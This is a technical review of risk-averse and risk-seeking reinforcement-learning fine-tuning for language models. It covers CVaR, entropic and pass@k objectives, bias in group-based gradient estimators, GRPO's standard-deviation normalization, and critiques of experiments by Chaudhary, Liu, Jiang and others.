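Zhang and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on movie reviews and Pythia models with 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters on dialogues. They set the CVaR parameter between 0.95 and 0.99, which by their definition means averaging the most extreme 5% to 1%. Ra-DPO generally ranked the response pairs at least as accurately as TDPO, with less drift. When they repeated the experiment with three random seeds, accuracy was about the same and drift stayed low, so the reduction in drift is better supported than any gain in accuracy.

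On the AlpacaEval prompts, the second version had a length-adjusted win rate of 55.7% against a GPT-4 model, compared with 52.2% for the corresponding version of TDPO. Small Pythia models beat GPT-4 more than half of the time, which suggests that the judge, a 12-billion-parameter open model, was unreliable. The experiments didn't measure the worst responses, and the paper warns that the method may not be fully effective against toxic or harmful content.

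### Tools and users

Most of this changes when something outside the model replies. In *Entropy-Regularized Token-Level Policy Optimization for Language Agent Reinforcement* (2024), an environment runs the model's text as a command and returns a new state and a reward. *Enhancing Multi-Step Reasoning Abilities of Language Models through Direct Q-Function Optimization* (2024) notes that transitions stay deterministic if a tool adds no randomness. A calculator meets this condition, but a live web search or a human user generally doesn't.

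The shortcut for valuing a partial response from the reference model's scores fails when replies, such as search results, are random. Suppose a model can answer directly for a sure score of 0.6, or call a search tool that leads to a score of 1 or 0 with equal chance. The tool call's true value is 0.5, because training can't make the better search result more likely. At β = 0.5, the shortcut values the call at 0.72, as if training could. If the reference model picks each option half of the time, the shortcut would raise tool calls to 56%, while the correct policy lowers them to 45%. The Gibbs construction still works and the ordinary objective remains time-consistent, but one has to average over replies before applying the exponential to the model's own choices.

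Static CVaR becomes inconsistent in the classical way, since an unpredictable reply plays the part of the coin. Gagne and Dayan compare three versions of CVaR on a grid that resembles a long task with setbacks. The agent can head right for a reward of 3 or quit on the left for a loss of 2. Any move may knock it downward toward a pit that costs 15, and moves to the right carry twice the risk. At α = 0.18, the agents behave as follows:

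- An agent that commits to its original static objective keeps heading for the goal, even beside the pit.
- An agent that applies CVaR afresh in each state sets out for the goal but turns back after being knocked down.
- The nested agent quits at the start.

A language agent that reassesses its risk after every failed tool call would resemble the second of these, carrying out part of a plan and then abandoning it.

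The entropic objective with KL inside is more useful here than in a single response, because the risk parameter affects the best policy. The KL penalty can't cancel the randomness in a tool's reply, just as it can't cancel noise in scores. The objective also stays time-consistent however random the replies are, because it is the exponential utility of an undiscounted total. In the search example, a risk-averse setting would make the tool call less likely and a risk-seeking one more likely, but neither would give the model a reason to change its plan halfway.

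## Which risk-sensitive gradient estimates are biased, and does sampling many responses fix them?

Sampling several responses to the same prompt removes the bias from some risk-sensitive gradient estimates but not from others. An estimate is biased if its average over many repetitions differs from the exact gradient. Two independent responses are enough for an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the within-prompt variance, and k responses are enough for that of the expected best score out of k. The entropic objective has no unbiased gradient estimate for any fixed number of responses, and the usual CVaR estimate is also biased, but both biases shrink as more responses are sampled. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the objective, and sampling more responses doesn't undo that change.

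N is the number of responses to one prompt, rᵢ is the score of response i, and gᵢ is the gradient of log π(yᵢ | x), the direction that makes response i more likely. The ordinary policy gradient is the average of rᵢgᵢ. Since gᵢ averages to zero, subtracting a baseline that doesn't depend on response i changes only the noise in the estimate.

### Double sampling

The variance is E[R²] − (E[R])², so its gradient is

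∇Var(R) = ∇E[R²] − 2 E[R] ∇E[R]

The gradient of the variance of the return R is ∇E[R²] − 2E[R]∇E[R]. A single episode gives unbiased estimates of ∇E[R²] and ∇E[R], namely R²g and Rg, where g is the gradient of the episode's log-probability. But multiplying R by Rg from the same episode gives a biased estimate of E[R]∇E[R], because the two factors are correlated. Their product is R²g, which averages to ∇E[R²], so the estimate of the variance gradient becomes R²g − 2R²g, or −R²g. If a response scores 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the exact gradient is (1 − 2p)∇p, but this estimate averages to −∇p, which has the wrong sign at p = 0.1. An unbiased estimate needs two independent episodes, one for each factor, which is why researchers call this the double-sampling problem.

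Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, used a running average in place of the second episode. After each episode, their algorithm makes three updates:

J ← J + a (R − J)
V ← V + a (R² − J² − V)
θ ← θ + b (R − c (R² − 2JR)) g

J tracks the average return, V tracks the variance, and θ stands for the policy's parameters. The penalty weight c is zero while V is below a chosen limit and grows in proportion to the excess. The step size b shrinks faster than a, so the policy barely moves while J and V catch up with it. This is the "two-timescale" method. Tamar and colleagues prove that it converges with probability one to a local optimum of the penalized objective. (The printed update has −2J where −2JR belongs. Since J times g averages to zero, the printed version would penalize E[R²] instead of the variance.)

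Later methods avoid the running averages because the two step sizes are hard to tune. *Mean-Variance Efficient Reinforcement Learning by Expected Quadratic Utility Maximization* (Kato, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2021) reviews one by Xie and colleagues, who replaced (E[R])² with the maximum over y of 2yE[R] − y². With y fixed, only plain averages remain, as in Xia and Yu's algorithm. The paper's own method drops the squared mean and minimizes the average squared distance between the return and a target, so one episode gives an unbiased gradient. However, if the agent could earn more than the target on average, it gives up reward to stay close to the target.

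### Comparing pairs of responses

All of these methods assume the agent learns from one episode at a time. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Measures of Variability for Risk-averse Policy Gradient*, point out that double sampling is not an obstacle if the agent can sample several episodes under the same policy. Group sampling does this for each prompt.

The cleanest solution starts from another formula for the variance, half the average squared difference between two independent draws:

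Var(R) = ½ E[(R₁ − R₂)²]

Changing the policy changes only how likely each response is, not its score. By symmetry, both responses contribute equally to the gradient, which is therefore E[(R₁ − R₂)² g₁]. Averaging over all pairs in a group gives the pairwise estimator:

∇Var ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ gᵢ · (1/(N − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} (rᵢ − rⱼ)²

Expanding the square shows why this works. The term rᵢ²gᵢ averages to ∇E[R²]. The term −2rⱼrᵢgᵢ averages to −2E[R]∇E[R], because responses i and j are independent. The term rⱼ²gᵢ averages to zero.

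The estimator is unbiased for any N ≥ 2. Using the group mean for E[R] would introduce a small bias, because the mean includes rᵢ. With 16 responses and p = 0.25, the biased estimate averages 0.41∇p, while the exact gradient is 0.50∇p.

The pairwise estimator is unbiased, but its weights are never negative, which adds noise. If 4 of 16 responses are correct, each correct one gets a weight of 0.80 and each wrong one 0.27. Subtracting twice the sample variance of the other 15 scores from each response's weight changes these to +0.46 and −0.15, which sum to zero over the group. The average gradient stays the same because the amount subtracted from a response's weight doesn't depend on that response.

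When the return Gᵢ includes the KL penalty, it also depends on the policy's parameters, so the weight for each pair becomes (Gᵢ − Gⱼ)² − 2β(Gᵢ − Gⱼ).

Squaring the differences also makes the update size sensitive to the scale of the scores. In tests on classical control problems, Luo and colleagues found that variance-based penalties led to unstable updates. The Gini deviation, ½E|R₁ − R₂|, was one of the more reliable alternatives. They derive its gradient through quantiles, but replacing the square with |rᵢ − rⱼ| in the pairwise argument gives an equivalent result in one line. For scores of 0 and 1, the Gini deviation equals the variance.

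### The entropic objective and its group average

The exact entropic weight on a response is exp(λr)/(λM), where M is the average of exp(λr) over the policy's responses to the prompt. RS-GRPO, the algorithm of Jiang and colleagues, estimates M with the group's own average:

advantage of response i = (1/λ) ( exp(λrᵢ) / group average of exp(λr) − 1 )

The ratio in this formula cannot exceed N, because exp(λrᵢ) is one of the N positive terms in the average. Suppose a model solves a problem 1% of the time, and a group of 16 responses contains one success.

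| λ | Exact ratio for the success | Estimated ratio | Average estimated gradient, as a share of the exact one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.9 | 5.3 | 69% |
| 4 | 35.5 | 12.6 | 31% |
| 8 | 96.8 | 15.9 | 14% |

The last column averages over all groups, including the 85% that contain no success. Jiang and colleagues compared these three settings and recommend λ = 2, where the bias is moderate. Raising λ from 4 to 8 nearly triples the exact ratio but increases the estimated one by only about a quarter, so most of the extra risk seeking has no effect on the model.

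Leaving response i out of the average solves the problem for the variance but makes it much worse here. At λ = 8, a lone success would be divided by an average of 1, giving a ratio of 2,981. Over all groups that contain the success, the ratio would average nearly 2,600 instead of 97.

No other choice of weights removes the bias. For right-or-wrong scores, the average of any such estimate from N responses is ∇p times a polynomial in p. The exact gradient has a factor of 1/M, where M = 1 + p(exp(λ) − 1), so it does not have this form. Dropping the logarithm and maximizing E[exp(λR)] allows an unbiased gradient estimate, but with right-or-wrong scores that objective is just a rescaled success rate, so it is no longer risk-sensitive.

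Information from outside the group can help. One option is to keep a running average of M for each prompt, following Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor, but the average goes out of date as the model changes, and a prompt may rarely come up again. The cap on the ratio also has a benefit, because without it a single response with a weight of 97 could dominate a whole batch.

### CVaR and its threshold

For CVaR, the unknown number is the threshold z, the quantile at level α. Tamar, Glassner and Mannor (2014), in *Optimizing the CVaR via Sampling*, derived the policy gradient

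∇CVaR_α(R) = E[ (R − z) g | R ≤ z ]

Here the baseline z is needed to make the gradient correct, as well as to reduce noise. When the policy changes, the probabilities inside the tail change, so the tail's boundary must move to keep a fraction α of outcomes inside it. The outcomes that cross the boundary have a return of z, and subtracting z accounts for them.

A policy gradient computed from only the worst responses must subtract the threshold from each score as a baseline. For example, if the threshold is 3 and the two worst scores are 1 and 2, the weights should be −2 and −1. Without the baseline, they are +1 and +2, so training makes the worst responses more likely. Tamar and colleagues show that omitting the baseline can make the error in the gradient arbitrarily large.

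The estimator sorts the N scores, takes the one in position αN (rounded up) as the threshold z, and averages over the responses that score at or below z. For continuous scores, its bias provably shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N. But when α = 0.05 and N = 16, αN is 0.8, which rounds up to 1, so z is the worst score. The response with that score is weighted by its score minus z, which is zero, so the estimated gradient is zero in every group. The same happens whenever N is at most 1/α.

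Estimates of CVaR itself are also too high on average when groups are small. The threshold formula takes a maximum over z, and choosing z to fit the sample can only raise the result on average. Suppose 5% of responses score 0 and the rest score 1. The true CVaR at α = 0.05 is 0. A group of 16 contains no failure 44% of the time, which gives an estimate of 1 instead of 0, so the estimated CVaR averages 0.44. Logging this number during training would make the model look much safer than it is.

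The bias can help. With right-or-wrong scores and α = 0.25, the exact gradient is zero whenever the failure rate is above 25%. At a failure rate of 30%, about a quarter of groups of 16 contain between one and three failures. In those groups, the estimator uses 1 as the threshold and makes the failures less likely, so the model can improve even though the exact gradient is zero.

Liu and colleagues replace the group's threshold with a prediction η from a separate network that takes the prompt and α as inputs. For each prompt, they maximize the expression inside the threshold formula for CVaR, using η as the threshold and the penalized return as the return. Because η doesn't come from the group, this expression is a plain average over responses, and they prove that its sampled gradient is unbiased at any group size. That gradient matches the CVaR gradient only if η is the true quantile. At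 any other η, the objective is a lower bound on the CVaR. The learned threshold therefore replaces a bias that depends on the group size with one that depends on the network's accuracy. If η is so low that no return falls below it, the policy gets no signal about its scores. If η is above every return, the policy maximizes the ordinary average, with a step 1/α times as large.

The network learns by the quantile update described earlier, scaled by 1/α, so unlike a group's sorted list, it can pool information from many prompts.

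When the KL penalty is inside the CVaR, the gradient contains an extra weight of −β/α on every response in the tail, because the penalty depends on the policy's parameters. In ordinary training the corresponding weight is −β on all responses, so its contribution averages to zero and code can omit it. With CVaR the weight applies only to the tail, so its contribution doesn't average to zero, and existing code that omits it will compute the wrong gradient.

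Even with a good threshold, the estimate stays noisy because only about αN responses carry any signal. For small α, Tamar and colleagues recommend importance sampling, which draws bad outcomes more often and then reweights them. *Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adjusts the sampling distribution during training and shows that the same bounds on the bias hold. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) instead adds a quantile term to the objective so that the agent learns from fewer samples. Importance sampling for fine-tuning would need a second model that writes bad responses more often but whose probabilities stay close enough to the first model's for the reweighting to work.

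### The best of k attempts

Users often sample a model several times and keep the best answer. The max@k objective is the expected highest score among k independent responses. For right-or-wrong scores it is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds:

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The max@k objective is risk-seeking. Both lotteries from the introduction pay 50 on average, but the expected best of two attempts is 50 for the sure 50 and 97.5 for the 5% chance of 1000. In general, max@k is a distorted mean with h(τ) = τ^(1/k), which shifts weight toward the highest quantiles.

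Walder and Karkhanis (2025), in *Pass@K Policy Optimization*, illustrate this with an agent that aims at a point on a line and misses by a random amount. The reward rises as the landing point approaches 1 and drops to zero beyond it. As k grows, the best aim moves closer to 1, because overshooting on some attempts barely lowers the score if another lands just short of 1.

The gradient of pass@k is k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹∇p. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (Thrampoulidis, Mahdavi and Deng, 2025) describes it as the ordinary gradient reweighted by the probability that k − 1 other attempts all fail. At k = 8, the factor is 7.5 for a prompt the model solves 1% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Unlike the entropic factor, this factor is a polynomial in p, so a group of at least k responses is enough to estimate it without bias. Walder and Karkhanis prove that no unbiased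 estimate of pass@k exists with fewer than k responses.

Their weights average over all subsets of size k in the group. A correct response gets a weight of k/N. A wrong one gets k/N times the probability that k − 1 of the other responses, picked at random, include a correct one. With four responses, one of them correct, and k = 2, the correct response gets 2/4 = 0.50. Each wrong response gets 0.50 × 1/3, about 0.17, because one of the other three responses is correct.

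The same averaging works for other scores. If four responses score 1, 2, 4 and 8, the six possible pairs have maxima of 2, 4, 4, 8, 8 and 8, and the estimate of max@2 is their average, 5.67.

Rewarding wrong responses adds noise, though it does no harm on average because correct responses get more reward. Walder and Karkhanis therefore subtract the best score among the other members of each subset, so a response gets credit only for improving on them. In the example, wrong responses then get zero reward.

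*On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (Takashiro, Nishimori et al., June 2026) showed that this version's advantage is still badly centered. The weights are never negative, because adding a response to the others can't lower their best score. Subtracting the average weight of the other responses from response i's weight would center the advantage, but it introduces bias. Those weights already depend on response i, because the estimator compared the other responses with it.

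Their solution, the leave-two-out baseline, recalculates the other responses' weights as if response i were not in the group. The result can be interpreted as the expected best score of a subset that includes response i, minus the expected best score of a subset of the same size that excludes it. The weights in the example are as follows.

| Version | Correct response | Each wrong response | Sum over the group |
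|---|---|---|---|
| No baseline | 0.50 | 0.17 | 1.00 |
| Improvement on the others | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Leave-two-out | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0 |

All three versions have the same average gradient. When Takashiro and colleagues trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, an approximate measure of gradient variance was 77.4% lower with the leave-two-out version than with the improvement version by the end of training. The new baseline needs a group of at least k + 1 responses. Jiang and colleagues also attribute the earlier method's poor results in their tests to its lack of negative weights. Walder and Karkhanis's paper does include another version whose weights can be negative and nearly balance in large groups, but their experiments focused on the one that improves on the others.

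Pass@k also helps to explain what RS-GRPO maximizes when its group average is far off. With right-or-wrong scores and a very large λ, its average update is the exact gradient of

(1/λ) ( pass@1 + pass@2/2 + … + pass@(N − 1)/(N − 1) )

The exact entropic gradient corresponds to the infinite sum, but with a group of 16 responses the sum stops at pass@15. The biased estimate therefore still corresponds to a sensible risk-seeking objective, but the group size limits how risk-seeking that objective can be, whatever the value of λ.

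### Dividing by the standard deviation

Standard GRPO has no risk parameter, but its advantage contains two group statistics. Subtracting a group mean that includes response i is harmless, because it only multiplies the average gradient by (N − 1)/N. Dividing by the group's standard deviation is different. For right-or-wrong scores, Thrampoulidis and colleagues show that, without clipping or a KL penalty, the update for a very large group is the gradient of 2 arcsin(√p) instead of p. This multiplies the ordinary gradient by

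1/√(p(1 − p))

The factor is 2 at a success rate of 50% and about 10 at 1% or 99%. Compared with maximizing the average score, GRPO therefore gives more weight to prompts that the model nearly always fails or nearly always solves.

Larger groups increase this departure from the average score. With 16 responses, the average factor is only 3.7 at a 1% success rate, because most groups contain no success, and 1.9 at a 50% success rate. The prompt with the 1% success rate therefore gets about twice the weight of the one with the 50% rate, and five times the weight in the limit of large groups.

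Because arcsin(√p) increases with p, the change doesn't affect the best policy when there is no KL penalty and the model can represent any policy. With a penalty outside the risk measure, the change does affect the best policy, because the factor replaces S in the earlier condition for the optimum. Thrampoulidis and colleagues find the same pattern in Chen and colleagues' pass@k method, which also divides by a standard deviation and, in large groups, maximizes (2/k) arcsin(√pass@k).

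When scores come from a reward model, dividing by the group's standard deviation can magnify trivial differences. A group split evenly between 0.50 and 0.51 gets the same advantages as one split evenly between 0 and 1. If the 0.01 difference is noise in the reward model, GRPO weights it as heavily as a real difference of 1. Jiang and colleagues leave the division out of RS-GRPO because of the bias it introduces.

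### Different prompts, rare successes and identical scores

Sampling many responses per prompt helps estimate the score distribution within each prompt, but not across prompts. If the objective is a plain average over prompts, using a random batch of them adds noise but no bias. But a nonlinear function of the pooled distribution, such as its variance, can also depend on differences between prompts, which comparisons within a group miss. Suppose a model always solves one of two equally common prompts and never solves the other, scoring 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. All score differences within a group are zero, but the pooled variance is 0.25. To estimate that variance, the pairwise estimator would have to compare responses to different, independently drawn prompts.

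For the pooled entropic objective or the pooled CVaR, the bias depends on the number of prompts in the batch as well as the number of responses. Even when the objective is an average over prompts, extra responses have limited value. Liu and colleagues' error bound for B prompts with N responses each is proportional to 1/(BN) + 1/B, and increasing N doesn't reduce the second term.

Rare successes make gradient estimates noisy, even when the estimates are unbiased. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98.4% of groups of 16 responses contain no success, and finding one takes about 63 groups on average. The pass@k gradient estimate is correct on average because very large values in the few groups with a success offset the zeros in the rest. Risk-seeking weights increase the effect of a success, but they don't make it occur sooner.

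Like GRPO's advantages, every centered estimate described here is zero when all the scores in a group are equal. For pass@k, the leave-two-out weights are also zero in any group with fewer than k wrong responses, because every subset of size k then contains a success. Jiang and colleagues criticize pass@k training for this, because the model stops improving on prompts it already solves fairly often, while RS-GRPO gets a signal from any group with mixed scores. But the weak signal comes mostly from the pass@k objective rather than the estimator, since even the exact pass@8 gradient factor is only 0.01 at a success rate of 60%.

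Jiang and colleagues discard groups that are all correct or all wrong and sample new ones until the batch is full. This makes the average update larger but doesn't change the relative weight of prompts, because the discarded groups contributed nothing. It can't help with a prompt the model never solves. If the training program keeps that prompt's groups and puts the KL penalty in the loss, the penalty is the only term left for the prompt, and it pulls the model back toward the reference policy.

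## What does risk-averse training do to language models?

Risk-averse training has raised language models' scores on their hardest prompts and the scores of their worst responses, but the experiments don't show that the risk measure itself caused the improvement. One of the two methods tested trains on the lowest-scoring responses in each batch, and the other trains a single model that takes the CVaR level α as an input. Both methods have to avoid training the model only on its failures, because it may then never learn from its successes, a problem that also affects agents in mazes and driving simulators.

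### Blindness to success

*Efficient Risk-Averse Reinforcement Learning* calls this problem blindness to success and illustrates it with a maze. The agent earns 16 points for reaching a target and loses one point per step, up to 32 points. A shortcut crosses a zone where, in 20% of episodes, a guard demands a random payment that averages 32 points. The expected payment is 6.4 points, so the shortcut has the best average return. But in the worst 5% of crossings the payment averages about 76 points, so an agent that maximizes CVaR at α = 0.05 should take the longer route.

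The standard CVaR gradient method doesn't find the long route, for the following reasons:

1. An untrained agent mostly wanders without meeting the guard or reaching the target. In one training run, as many as 90% of episodes ended this way, all with the same low return.
2. The worst 5% of a batch then usually consists of such episodes, so the threshold z equals their return.
3. The gradient weights each of these episodes by its return minus z, which is zero. It ignores the successful episodes because they are above the threshold.
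4. The policy therefore doesn't change, and the next batch looks the same.

If a fraction b > α of episodes share the lowest return, the chance of escaping within n steps is at most n exp(−2N(b − α)²), where N is the batch size. With b = 0.25, α = 0.05 and N = 400, the chance of escaping within a million steps is less than one in ten million. Right-or-wrong scores create the same trap in fine-tuning, but reward models rarely give exact ties, so the bound doesn't directly apply to reward-model scores.

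The paper's algorithm, CeSoR, starts training with α = 1, so that the agent learns from every episode, and gradually lowers α to the target level. It also learns which conditions lead to low returns, such as a guard who charges a lot, and samples them more often. The agent can then see the long route succeed under bad conditions, instead of only failures. Sampling directly from the tail would also reduce the variance of the gradient estimate to at most α times its usual value, which is at least a 20-fold reduction at α = 0.05.

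In the maze, CeSoR learned the long route, while the standard method failed. In a driving task, it kept a safe distance from the car ahead. In the sample episodes, the risk-neutral agent had an accident and the standard risk-averse agent stayed too far back. In a third task, CeSoR handled a peak in user requests with fewer servers than the standard risk-averse agent. It achieved a higher CVaR and a higher average than the standard method, so caution alone doesn't explain the standard method's poor average.

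CeSoR's sampler requires some control over the environment. In fine-tuning, the trainer has this control over the choice of prompts. Within a single prompt, only the model's own sampling is random, so there are no outside conditions to make harder.

### Training on the lowest scores in a batch

Chaudhary and colleagues adopted the gradual schedule but not the sampler. Each batch contains one response to each of 128 prompts, and the schedule sets how many of the lowest-scoring responses the model trains on.

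The first 30 steps use all 128 responses. The number then falls steadily until 95% of the way through training, when it reaches 52 for movie reviews (α = 0.4) and 26 for Wikipedia comments (α = 0.2). The movie-review run has 194 steps, about one pass through the data, so the model trains at its target of 52 responses for only about the last ten steps. Over the whole run, it trains on nearly three quarters of the responses it generates, which is a mild form of risk aversion.

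The model has to continue a movie review positively, or a Wikipedia comment or passage of web text without toxicity. Existing classifiers provide the scores. Most experiments used GPT-2 (117 million parameters) after ordinary fine-tuning on positive or non-toxic text. One used GPT-J (6 billion parameters). Higher values in the table are better, and those without a standard deviation come from a single run.

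| Task and model | Hardest prompts, ordinary RLHF | Hardest prompts, risk-averse | All prompts, ordinary RLHF | All prompts, risk-averse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, GPT-2 | −1.16 ± 0.37 | **−0.44** ± 0.51 | – | – |
| Wikipedia comments, GPT-2 | 1.69 ± 0.03 | **2.06** ± 0.06 | – | – |
| Web text, GPT-2 | 2.56 ± 0.08 | **2.83** ± 0.05 | 4.29 | **4.58** |
| Movie reviews, GPT-J | −1.51 | **−1.11** | 1.01 | **1.24** |

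The toxicity results are clear, but the GPT-2 result for movie reviews is less certain, because the three runs of each method differed from each other almost as much as the methods did. The GPT-J run covered only 70% of the training data. To save memory, it also used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as the reference policy, so the KL penalty pulled GPT-J toward a much smaller model.

These scores are averages over the worst prompts, not over the worst responses to each prompt, so they don't show whether the model became more consistent across repeated answers to the same prompt.

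The measured side effects were small. Perplexity, which measures how poorly the model predicts a fixed set of ordinary texts, rose by 4% to 7%. The variety of words and phrases within each response barely changed, but this measure doesn't capture whether different responses to the same prompt resemble each other.

### A higher average from a cautious objective

The higher average scores are surprising. Among all policies with the same KL divergence from the reference model, a fully optimized risk-neutral policy has the highest average score. If a risk-averse policy scores higher on average than one trained with ordinary, risk-neutral RLHF, either the ordinary policy was not fully optimized or the risk-averse policy moved further from the reference model.

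The second explanation fits both the increase in perplexity and a comparison between risk levels on movie reviews, where lowering α from 0.4 to 0.2 raised the average score from 1.57 to 1.76 and perplexity from 46.3 to 48.6. Chaudhary and colleagues adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target, but in the risk-averse runs they estimate it only from the selected responses. The two methods can therefore drift by different amounts even with the same target. Low-scoring responses tend to have smaller log-ratios, which would make the estimate too low, but hard prompts may require larger changes, which would make it too high.

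The selection also doesn't give the CVaR gradient, because that gradient needs the tail's threshold as its baseline. Chaudhary and colleagues instead use PPO's critic, trained only on the selected responses. Suppose the batch's cutoff is 2, and an easy prompt has responses that score 0, 1 or 10, with 0 and 1 equally common. The critic should learn to predict 0.5 for this prompt, which gives the 1 a positive weight even though it is a bad response. Their code then shifts the advantages so that they average zero.

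On a hard prompt where nearly every response falls below the cutoff, this update is almost the same as ordinary RLHF. The method may therefore work mainly by training more on hard prompts. Ordinary RLHF with extra hard prompts and the same overall KL divergence would test this, but it wasn't among the baselines.

### One model with an adjustable risk level

Choosing α in advance is awkward, because a medical assistant and a story writer need different amounts of caution. Liu and colleagues therefore train one model that takes α as an input. They freeze the original weights and add five small sets of corrections to the attention layers:

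weights at level α = original weights + Σ m_k(α) × correction k

A small network turns α into five mixing weights m_k, which are positive and sum to 1. This adds about 1% to the 70 million parameters of the Pythia-70M model. Putting α into the prompt as text needed no extra parameters but worked less well. Correcting only the output layer worked almost as well as correcting the attention layers.

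The network that predicts the CVaR threshold receives the prompt only as an average of its token embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). This average ignores word order, so the prediction is probably rough.

Each of the 10,000 training steps uses 8 prompts and 32 responses to each, with α drawn from 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. To test the model, Liu and colleagues generate 64 responses to each new prompt and average the lowest fraction α of their scores. This measures the worst responses to each prompt, which Chaudhary and colleagues didn't do. The test scores exclude the KL penalty used in training.

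The table shows results for Pythia-70M at two levels that were not in the training set. The safety scores come from a model that rates harmfulness, and the review scores are probabilities of positive sentiment. The fixed-level and separate models use Chaudhary and colleagues' method.

| Model | Safety, α = 0.2 | Safety, α = 0.8 | Reviews, α = 0.2 | Reviews, α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −2.83 | −2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
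| Trained at α = 0.1 | 8.48 | 9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Trained at α = 0.9 | 5.57 | 8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Separate model for each level | **8.58** | **9.21** | **0.68** | **0.91** |
| One model with α as input | 8.54 | 9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The single model nearly matches models trained for the exact level tested. The reported results are similar for toxicity, for Pythia-2.8B on all three tasks, and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the safety task. At the levels used in training, the single model also scored slightly below the separately trained ones. A separate judge, Gemma 4 31B, preferred the responses of the separately trained Pythia-70M models on the safety task 52% to 56% of the time.

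Liu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error at levels between those used in training. The bound is at least 2h/α_min times the range of penalized returns, where h is the gap between training levels and α_min is the lowest level. With h = 0.2 and α_min = 0.1, the bound is at least four times that range, so it guarantees nothing here, and the support for in-between levels comes from the experiments.

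The experiments can't show everything that risk-averse training makes worse, because they don't include ordinary RLHF as a baseline or measure diversity. The scores at α = 0.8 are the closest to an average. Training at 0.1 instead of 0.9 lowered that score from 0.89 to 0.79 on reviews, but raised it from 8.74 to 9.14 on the safety task, so there was no visible trade-off on the latter.

### Scores that cannot all be right

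Some of the published scores are inconsistent. On reviews, the Pythia-70M model trained at α = 0.9 has a reported CVaR of 0.69 at level 0.6 and 0.89 at level 0.8. The worst 60% of responses then contribute 0.6 × 0.69 = 0.414 to the average, and the worst 80% contribute 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.712. The responses between those two levels would have to average (0.712 − 0.414) / 0.2 = 1.49, but the scores are probabilities and can't exceed 1, so the two numbers can't describe the same responses. They could come from different training runs, or from a scoring procedure other than the one described.

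The differences between model sizes are also suspiciously regular. All 60 scores for the fixed-level Pythia-2.8B models exceed the corresponding Pythia-70M scores by a constant 0.05 on safety, 0.01 on reviews and 0.005 on toxicity. The Llama scores exceed the Pythia-70M scores by 0.11 or 0.12. Separate training runs wouldn't normally produce such regular differences, so the larger models shouldn't count as independent confirmation until someone reproduces the results.

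### Why would α matter at all?

Liu and colleagues put the KL penalty inside CVaR, so α should have no effect on a fully optimized, unrestricted model. In their experiments, however, it has a large effect. On the safety task, the same trained Pythia-70M models scored 8.55 with α set to 0.16 and 6.12 with α set to 0.46, measured on the worst fifth of responses in both cases. Differences between training runs can't explain this gap.

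If these numbers are right, the model is far from the theoretical optimum. At α = 0.46, the worst fifth of responses averages 6.1, and the reported CVaR implies that the next quarter or so averages about 10.7. At the optimum, a score difference of 4.6 would change the relative odds of two responses by a factor of exp(4.6/β), which is e⁹² for β = 0.05. Training a small model with its original weights frozen is very unlikely to have changed the odds that much.

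Several causes could produce a dependence on α:

- **Unfinished training.** Different objectives can lead to the same optimum by different routes. A low α may also partly act as a higher learning rate, because it enlarges the updates when the predicted threshold is too high.
- **Limited parameters.** If the model can't represent the Gibbs policy, α can matter however long training continues.
- **Sample selection.** The KL-inside proof doesn't cover the way Chaudhary and colleagues choose the tail, so their results don't conflict with it.
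- **Sampling settings.** Liu and colleagues generate training responses with top-p sampling at 0.9, which discards the least likely tokens at each step. The training data then doesn't come from the exact policy whose probabilities appear in the penalty, and some rare responses never appear in it.

The experiments do little to separate these causes. Raising the number of correction sets from 5 to 16 improved the average safety score by only 0.4%, and using 32 made it slightly worse. This suggests that the number of sets isn't the main limit. However, the rest of the model stayed frozen, and the comparison doesn't show whether α had less effect in the larger versions.

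With only one set, the mixing weight is always 1, so the model can't respond to α. Its safety score at α = 0.2 was 7.34, compared with 8.54 for five sets. Liu and colleagues treat this comparison as a test of capacity, but using one set also removes the α input. Keeping five sets and giving the network a constant α would separate the two effects.

They also trained separate models with their own method at each risk level, and these mostly scored higher than the models trained with Chaudhary and colleagues' method. The two methods choose the tail differently, use different baselines and draw different numbers of responses per prompt, so the comparison can't show which difference matters.

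Longer training would be a more useful test. If unfinished training is the main cause, the gap between low and high α should shrink as training continues, but if limited parameters are the cause, it should remain. Another test would be to calculate the score minus the KL penalty for many responses to the same prompt. These values should be nearly equal close to the optimum, so a large spread would show that the model hasn't reached it.

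### A model told α at the start

Godbout and Durand's result against a single policy for every starting risk level does not rule out a language model with an adjustable risk level. The result applies to policies whose only inputs are the current state and an updated risk level, which may not be enough to recover the starting level.

A model that writes one response doesn't lose this information, because it receives the prompt and the starting α together, and Liu and colleagues hold that α fixed while the model writes. The model can use a different distribution of responses for each α, limited only by the difficulty of fitting them all into one network. The same is true if CVaR pools many prompts, because the model still sees the original α after the prompt is drawn.

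When the model uses tools or works over several turns, it should keep both the original α and the full transcript. Replacing α with an updated level could bring back the classical problem.

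## What does risk-seeking training do to language models?

Risk-seeking training has made small language models more likely to solve a mathematics problem at least once in many attempts, usually with little loss of single-attempt accuracy. The gain probably comes from giving hard prompts more weight during training. *RiskPO* (Ren, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) reports similar gains from emphasizing low scores instead of high ones. These results are consistent because the methods compare different sets of scores.

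### More accurate, but fewer problems solved

Training on average correctness can raise pass@1, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, while lowering pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Suppose a model solves one problem 50% of the time and another 5% of the time. If training moves these rates to 95% and 0%, the average pass@1 rises from 27.5% to 47.5%. But the average pass@32 falls from 90% to 50%, because the model now never solves the second problem.

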